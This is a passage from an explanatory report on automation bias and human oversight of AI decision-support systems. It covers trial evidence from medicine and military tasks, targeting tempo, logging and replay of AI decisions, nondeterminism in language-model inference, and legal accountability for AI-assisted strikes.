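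The proportion of errors is harder to choose. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A trial in which half the outputs are wrong will therefore tend to make operators more suspicious than they would be at work. But with a realistic error rate of 1%, the trial would have to run for a long time to produce enough errors.

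Twenty errors per group, as in the truck example, are too few. Even if the explanations had no effect, a gap at least as wide as 8 against 3 would appear by chance in about one trial in six. The usual formula for the number of decisions on wrong outputs that each group needs is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a fall from 40% to 15% requires about 46 decisions per group, and detecting a rise from 40% to 50% requires about 384. More decisions are needed if each operator makes several of them, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

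The group without the system is necessary because people can make the same mistake as the software on their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a study in which 13 Spanish family doctors carried out 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. The assistant could be responsible only for the 17-point difference, which could also be due to chance in such a small study. Overall, displaying the suggestions raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's top three diagnoses was correct from 62.3% to 74.6%. One author works for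 the company that makes the assistant.

Questionnaires cannot replace observing what people do. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

### Trials with medical staff

Most of the evidence comes from medicine and from experiments with the general public. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Effects are given as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever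 was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor confidence reports made a significant difference.

The losses occurred where the AI was better than the people (g = −0.54), while combining the two beat either alone where the people were better (g = 0.46). In one experiment on recognising birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 55% of the time and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. This is a difficulty for laws that rely on human review, since organisations have most reason to buy software that outperforms their staff.

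But the meta-analysis compares overall performance, so it can't show whether explanations changed how many errors people caught. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, came closer to testing this by showing clinicians a deliberately biased model. They randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see AI predictions with or without image explanations. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail.

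| AI model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy of 73.0% without AI. For the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even the top of that range would make up less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost with the biased model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the images highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The highlighting was accurate enough to reveal the bias, but it did not stop clinicians from following the model.

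*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller experiment in which heat maps also added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans, and AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

Written reasons look better at first. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, while the others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped doctors find and correct the model's errors, but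 their own figures give little support for this:

| What the radiologists saw | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 91–94% | 30% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. With step-by-step reasons, the radiologists were more willing to accept correct diagnoses but followed wrong ones about as often as before. The model was also right in 16 of the 20 cases in this format, instead of 15. The percentages are rough because each format had only four to seven wrong cases, but the pattern resembles the truck example. An assessor who saw only the gain of 7.2 points would have approved the explanations as a safeguard against errors.

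The ranked list did worst, although it was meant to encourage doctors to consider alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues think five named options look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. A screen that offers "military vehicle or civilian lorry" could have the same effect on an officer looking at a combine harvester.

### Trials of military tasks

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds. They gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

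People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these rates include changes towards both right and wrong advice, so they measure how much people relied on the AI rather than how well they judged it.

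Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and separated the two. After statistical adjustment, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5%) than when testing was still in progress (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This gives some support to the idea that a good test record can inform an operator's judgement.

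Military education may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it because the cadets were already better at the task, identifying 77% of the practice aircraft correctly against 52% for the public, and took part three years later. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is a poor measure of distrust because it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

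Neither experiment tested an explanation. Both made participants commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have protected them, and an officer who sees the yellow box first doesn't have that protection.

### When explanations make checking cheaper

People are more likely to check a machine's answer when checking is easy. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford showed this in a 2023 study in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to rely on the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the answer easy to check.

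An enlarged picture of the truck bed with the caption "launch tube on the truck bed" might cut the officer's check from a minute to five seconds. A heat map over the whole truck saves no time, because the officer still has to work out what the software detected there. The runway display in Daedalean's landing aid passes this test because a pilot can compare the marked corners with the real ones at a glance.

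Buyers should therefore ask how long an operator takes to discover that an output is wrong, with and without the explanation. If the explanation doesn't shorten that time, it is more likely to persuade the operator than to help them check the output. A quick check is useless if the operator repeats the software's mistake, for instance because the enlarged picture is too blurred to distinguish a launch tube from a pipe.

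### Patriot, Gaza and Iran

Trials usually give operators the evidence they need and the freedom to refuse, but real operations may not provide either. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and identification of friendly aircraft. Units also habitually relied on the automatic settings.

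The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their own communications equipment had not arrived, so they had a limited picture of the airspace. A faithful explanation of the classification might have included the steep descent, the speed and the lack of a friendly identification signal, but these fitted both an enemy missile and a returning aircraft whose identification equipment had failed. The crew needed a second source of information and time to consult it.

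Operators can also reject correct outputs. When the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. A trial should therefore count the correct outputs that operators reject, especially warnings not to fire.

The length of the human check in Gaza is disputed. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported anonymous Israeli intelligence officers' claims about Lavender, a system that rated residents by how likely they were to be militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the magazine reported that the check was mainly meant to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It denied using AI to identify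 terrorists and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, think the account of decisions made in seconds is probably wrong. They think Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Israel's use of AI systems in targeting is well documented, but only detailed records could establish how long officers spent on each target and what they looked at. Even if the figure of 20 seconds is true, that might be enough time for a final approval after another team had spent an hour on the file, but it would be far too short if nobody else had checked the target.

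There is better evidence of how quickly US forces selected targets in the 2026 war against Iran than of how well they checked them. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report from March, write that US Central Command used the Maven system extensively. Information that used to take hours or days reportedly reached senior commanders within minutes, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. This doesn't prove that anyone approved targets carelessly, because time saved gathering information can be spent checking it. It also doesn't show how many recommendations officers rejected or how many of the approved ones were wrong.

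The Pentagon's directive on human judgement over the use of force sets no minimum time for a review. To answer its critics, an army could plant errors in the system's output, test whether operators catch them at the pace of a real campaign, and publish the results without revealing actual targets.

### Deciding before seeing the output

One remedy is to make operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this on trainee teachers in China. In two groups of 80, each participant judged 12 classroom scenarios with AI advice, half of it misleading. An answer counted as correct only if both the teaching plan and the reason for it matched the experts' choice, so participants were less likely to be right by luck.

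When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct answer were 1.91 times as high for those who decided first. If 40% of the other group had answered correctly, for example, 56% of those who decided first would have. Their odds of completely copying the misleading advice were 60% lower. With good advice, those who decided first did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no clear advantage in whether doctors saw an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers. In the trial, 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, seeing the AI first was better by 8.9 points. But the researchers planted no errors,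 and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors in either group. Deciding first slightly lowers accuracy when the advice is good and improves it when the advice is bad, which is a reasonable trade-off for targeting.

The software also has to work independently of the operator. When the doctors in the same trial went first, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The software should therefore produce its label before it receives an officer's first impression of the truck.

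### Planting test cases in daily work

A long run of right answers can make people less careful about checking the next one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

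Organisations can interrupt such runs by planting known errors in the daily workload and telling operators afterwards whether they caught them. Airport security similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. None of the trials above measured how well this works for people who review AI outputs, so an army would have to test it before relying on it. Planted errors also let the army keep measuring the rejection rate after the system enters use. If 20 officers each receive five planted errors a week, the army gets 100 measurements a week. The system must make it impossible for a planted target to reach a weapon.

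### Training

A course on AI may satisfy the EU AI Act's requirement on awareness of automation bias, but on its own it is weak protection against that bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions on six cases, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors offered suggestions with planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered unaltered suggestions. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

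Every doctor in that trial had taken the course, so the course may have helped somewhat. Specific warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias themselves. In the mammogram experiment, experts resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced readers did, but they still misread over half of the cases that had them. Armies should therefore keep training officers to identify vehicles without the software, and include practice on its known errors.

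### Limiting the tempo

Officers need enough time to use any of these methods, but the trials provide little direct evidence on how much is enough. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3.4 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. Testers can measure that effect for a particular system by giving some officers one minute per target and others four, then comparing how many errors they catch. The same trial can check whether the system meets EASA's objective that an explanation arrive when the user needs it.

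The result then limits how many targets a unit can handle:

time per target = number of reviewers × working time / number of targets

If the software proposes 1,000 targets a day and two officers review them in eight-hour shifts, they have about 58 seconds for each target. If the trial shows that officers need four minutes, the unit needs nine officers or has to cut the number of targets to 240 a day. Review time matters more as staffs shrink. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000.

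A limit on tempo works only if unreviewed targets are dropped or held for the next shift. Officers also need to know that their commander won't treat a slow day or a high rate of refusals as poor performance.

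## Reconstructing a decision after the event

Even an army that limits its tempo and tests its officers will sometimes attack the wrong truck. Investigators then have to find out what caused the mistake and whether anyone was at fault. They may have months to study a decision the officer made in four minutes, and they can use technical explanations that would be useless on the officer's screen. But they depend on records that somebody chose to keep beforehand.

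### What to record

| Record | Example for the truck | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Input as received | The compressed video frame and the time the camera took it | Whether the software had a poor or outdated picture |
| Model version | The exact weights, and the program and hardware that ran them | Whether they are testing the same software |
| Settings | The confidence cut-off, the traffic estimate and who set them | Whether someone had made the system more permissive |
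| Data lineage | The sources and labels of the training and test pictures | Where a fault came from and who could have found it |
| What the screen showed | The yellow box, the explanation and any warnings | What the officer could have known |
| What the officer did, and when | Opened a second camera at 14:22:40, approved at 14:23:05 | Whether the officer checked anything |

The saved picture has to be the one the model received, because the model might label the sharper original on the drone differently. The screen needs its own record, because another window may cover a warning that the software issued. The clocks must also agree. If one log runs 30 seconds ahead of another, an officer who ignored a warning may seem to have approved the target before the warning appeared.

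Limited storage rarely justifies keeping less data. With one five-megabyte picture per label, 1,000 labels a day take about 1.8 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Continuous video would take far more.

### Flight recorders

Airliners already carry records of this kind. *AS-2 Flight Recorders* (2018), a specification from Singapore's aviation authority (CAAS), lists 82 measurements for aeroplanes, including the nose's angle up or down, recorded four times a second. The flight data recorder normally keeps the last 25 hours of operation. Operators normally inspect the recordings every year, and a recorder that misses one mandatory measurement counts as out of order.

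Flight recorders also increasingly capture what the crew saw and did. According to the *Manual on Flight Crew-Machine Interface Recordings* (2021), published by ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, international rules now call for recording what electronic displays showed the crew and which switches they operated. For text messages that direct the flight, the Singaporean specification also calls for recording, as far as practicable, when each message appeared and when the crew responded. An army could copy that requirement almost word for word for targeting software.

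How long a record is kept matters as much as what it contains. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and passed over two aircraft before climbing away. Before the airline understood how serious the incident was, the cockpit voice recorder had recorded over the crew's conversation. Investigators still identified several safety problems, but they had no direct evidence of how the crew made its decisions. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) cites this case in raising the minimum recording time for new aircraft from two hours to 25, which adds at most about $5,200 to the cost of each recorder.

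A wrong strike can take much longer to come to light than a near miss at an airport. Logs of targeting decisions should therefore be kept for more than a month.

### Logs under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. This list omits the model version and what the screen showed. It also covers only inputs that led to a match, so it would not help someone investigate why the system missed a wanted person.

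*Article 12* takes effect on the same dates as Articles 13 and 14, beginning in December 2027. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs, "to the extent such logs are under their control", for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The engineering guide *Record-Keeping* gives the same six-month minimum for deployers under Article 26.

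Legal disputes often last longer than six months. The Vienna court referred CK's case to the Court of Justice in 2022 and received its answer in 2025. A bank that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to show what its software did to an applicant who is still in court.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary system logs of inputs, outputs and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together. It proposes that logs also record when authority passes between person and system, when a person was supposed to check the output, and who owned the final decision. Article 12 does not clearly require all of this, so a court might accept less, but the proposal is sound practical advice. If Herbert's log contains only the hiring system's score and the word "rejected", a panel investigating April's complaint cannot tell whether he considered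 her application.

No treaty lists what a targeting system must record, and the AI Act excludes military systems. The operational logs that Utrecht University proposed in Geneva would have gone into the draft's paragraph on investigations, according to the United Nations transcript. For now, the three fields compare as follows:

| | Airliners | High-risk AI in the EU | Military targeting software |
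|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the record | Rules list them in detail | Rules list them only for remote biometric identification | Each state decides |
| Minimum period | 25 hours of operation on most new airliners | Usually six months | No international minimum |
| Who investigates | An independent safety authority | Regulators and courts | Usually the armed forces themselves |

### Replaying the case

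With a complete record, investigators can run the decision again:

1. They load the recorded model version and settings and give the model the recorded input.
2. They check that the output matches the log. If it doesn't, they have to find out why before going on.
3. They change one thing, note the new output and change it back.
4. They repeat this for each suspected cause, then change some of them together, in case any one was enough by itself.

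Suppose the truck turned out to be a civilian lorry carrying a pipe. The replay might give these results:

| Change | Output |
|---|---|
| None | Military vehicle, 87% (as in the log) |
| Edit out the pipe | Military vehicle, 85% |
| Use the drone's uncompressed picture | Civilian lorry, 74% |
| Use the previous model version | Civilian lorry, 71% |

The pipe hardly mattered, though it looked like the obvious explanation. The mistake happened only with both the compressed picture and the latest update, because undoing either one corrects the label. Investigators can now ask whoever approved the update whether they had tested it on compressed video. If investigators also need to know how the update changed the model's processing, they can use circuit analysis.

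### When the same request gives a different answer

Replaying a decision relies on the same model treating the same input in the same way. Language models often don't, even when the operator turns off the random choice between possible next words. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports a test in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with randomness set to zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or word fragments). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

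The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240. A server processes requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the additions, so the answer to one user can depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model chooses, and every later word depends on that one.

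In the Feynman example both versions are true, but in an intelligence summary the same effect could turn "probably military" into "possibly military". Image software that processes pictures in batches can have the same rounding differences, but it doesn't build each output on the previous one, so the differences should matter only when a score is very close to the cut-off.

Thinking Machines fixed the problem by making the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 after some improvement. An army or a bank could usually accept that delay for decisions it may later have to defend.

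The fix that makes replays consistent has to be running when the original decision is made. If investigators install it afterwards, their replays will match one another but may not match the answer the officer saw. Results can also differ between hardware types and software versions, so the log should record both.

Without the fix, investigators should replay the request many times and report how often each answer appears. Suppose the officer saw an answer that the model gives in only 0.8% of runs, as rare as "New York City" was. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the number of runs they need is:

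n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.008) ≈ 373

A single failed replay therefore does not prove that someone falsified the log. Investigators test a suspected cause by comparing how often the system gives the same answer with and without that cause present. They also need a saved copy of the original answer because they may be unable to reproduce it.

### From cause to fault

A successful replay can establish what caused the wrong label, but not whether the officer or the commander was right to rely on that label. That depends on what they knew, what they had time to check, and their training and orders. The log helps with some of this, for example by showing that the officer opened a second camera 25 seconds before approving the truck.

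Investigators cannot rerun the officer's decision, but they can show the same screen, mixed in with ordinary cases, to other officers with the same training. If 18 out of 20 also approve the truck, it is hard to call the first officer unusually careless. The fault may then lie with whoever designed the screen or the training.

Criminal responsibility usually requires more than carelessness. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person must generally have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The Yugoslavia tribunal's Galić judgment also accepted recklessness, though not negligence, for the crime of attacking civilians. Investigators have to look for a commander's state of mind in orders, messages and testimony, because no analysis of a neural network can reveal it. If a commander read a message reporting that half the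 flags were wrong and lowered the cut-off the next morning, the settings log shows when the cut-off changed and the message shows what the commander knew.

### Whether anyone is responsible

Some scholars fear that autonomous weapons will leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a serious wrong done by a machine. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that the programmer may have warned of the risk, the commander may have been unable to predict the attack, and punishing a machine makes no sense. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Victims’ Rights* (Rinaudo, 2026) applies this concern to victims, who may be left without a remedy as human involvement decreases, because accountability under international law depends on identifying a responsible human. Command responsibility does not easily fill the gap, because it holds commanders responsible for crimes committed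 by their forces, and software cannot commit a crime.

The usual reply is that the people who chose to deploy the system and rely on it are responsible. In Geneva, Peru and Mozambique both insisted that responsibility cannot pass to machines, according to the United Nations transcript. The non-governmental delegation IHLYI added that individuals in private companies who design, program or support a weapon may also be responsible. A Canadian tribunal reasoned the same way in a 2024 civil case, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay.

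The reply is convincing for a commander who knew about a fault or recklessly ignored it. It is weaker when several people were each a little careless, for example when an engineer skipped one test, a reviewer trusted the engineer and an officer hurried. Perhaps none of them committed a war crime, although military discipline may still apply. An army can reduce this problem by naming one person who must approve each update and each change to the cut-off, and who is responsible if a test is missing.

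Sometimes civilians are harmed even though nobody was careless. This can also happen with a defective shell, and the law does not treat every accident as a crime. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state that violates the law of war may have to pay compensation even if no individual is guilty. But if everyone took all feasible precautions, there may have been no violation, and the victims may have no right to compensation. A state could close this gap by promising to compensate civilians without proof of fault.

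### Secret models and records

A supplier may refuse to hand over a model because it is a trade secret. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, a court or regulator sees the disputed information first. The same approach would work for replay, with an independent expert running the model, but only if the old version still exists. Suppliers of online models regularly replace them, so the buyer's contract should require the supplier to preserve every version used for a serious decision, or to deposit a copy with a third party.

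Records are harder to obtain when they belong to the party under investigation. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg they blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

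The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, describes a separate delay to an intelligence review. An inquiry had begun in March and interviewed service members, but the Pentagon had not published the findings by 23 October. That day the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, outsiders can't tell what that person saw. If the satellite image was out of date, a faithful explanation of Maven's recommendation might have described the old image accurately. The most useful evidence would be records of the date of the image on the screen, the wording of the recommendation and what the approver opened, which the Pentagon holds if they exist.

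Civil aviation deals with this conflict of interest through Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. The annex requires the investigating authority to be independent of the aviation regulators. In March 2026 ICAO approved changes that make clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. New guidance suggests that a state with a conflict of interest could hand the investigation to another state. The changes apply from November 2028.

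Aviation investigators get this access partly because they do not assign blame. An Annex 13 investigation exists solely to prevent accidents and must stay separate from any proceedings about liability. States may not release cockpit voice recordings or witness statements for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. Desjardin (2020) explains in *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* that without this protection, people may stop speaking openly to investigators. The pilots' federation IFALPA opposes any use of onboard recordings other than for accident investigation.

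An inquiry into a possible war crime can't adopt that rule, because its purpose is to find out who was to blame. An army could instead hold two inquiries, one for safety and one for blame. Both would receive the machine's inputs, outputs and settings, but statements officers made to the safety inquiry would normally stay there. Annex 13 makes a similar distinction, since its list of protected records does not include basic flight data such as speed and altitude. However, two inquiries can interfere with each other. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, parallel criminal or judicial proceedings are the most common reason for late or missing accident reports, and national security is another.

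The draft discussed in Geneva called for effective "internal" mechanisms of investigation. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", which would have left more room for outside investigators. States that refuse to admit outsiders could still make their own records harder to falsify. Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from each day's log, and any later change to the log would produce a different hash. An army could deposit each day's hash with a court or another state without revealing any targets. This would expose later tampering, but it could not prove that the log was originally complete.
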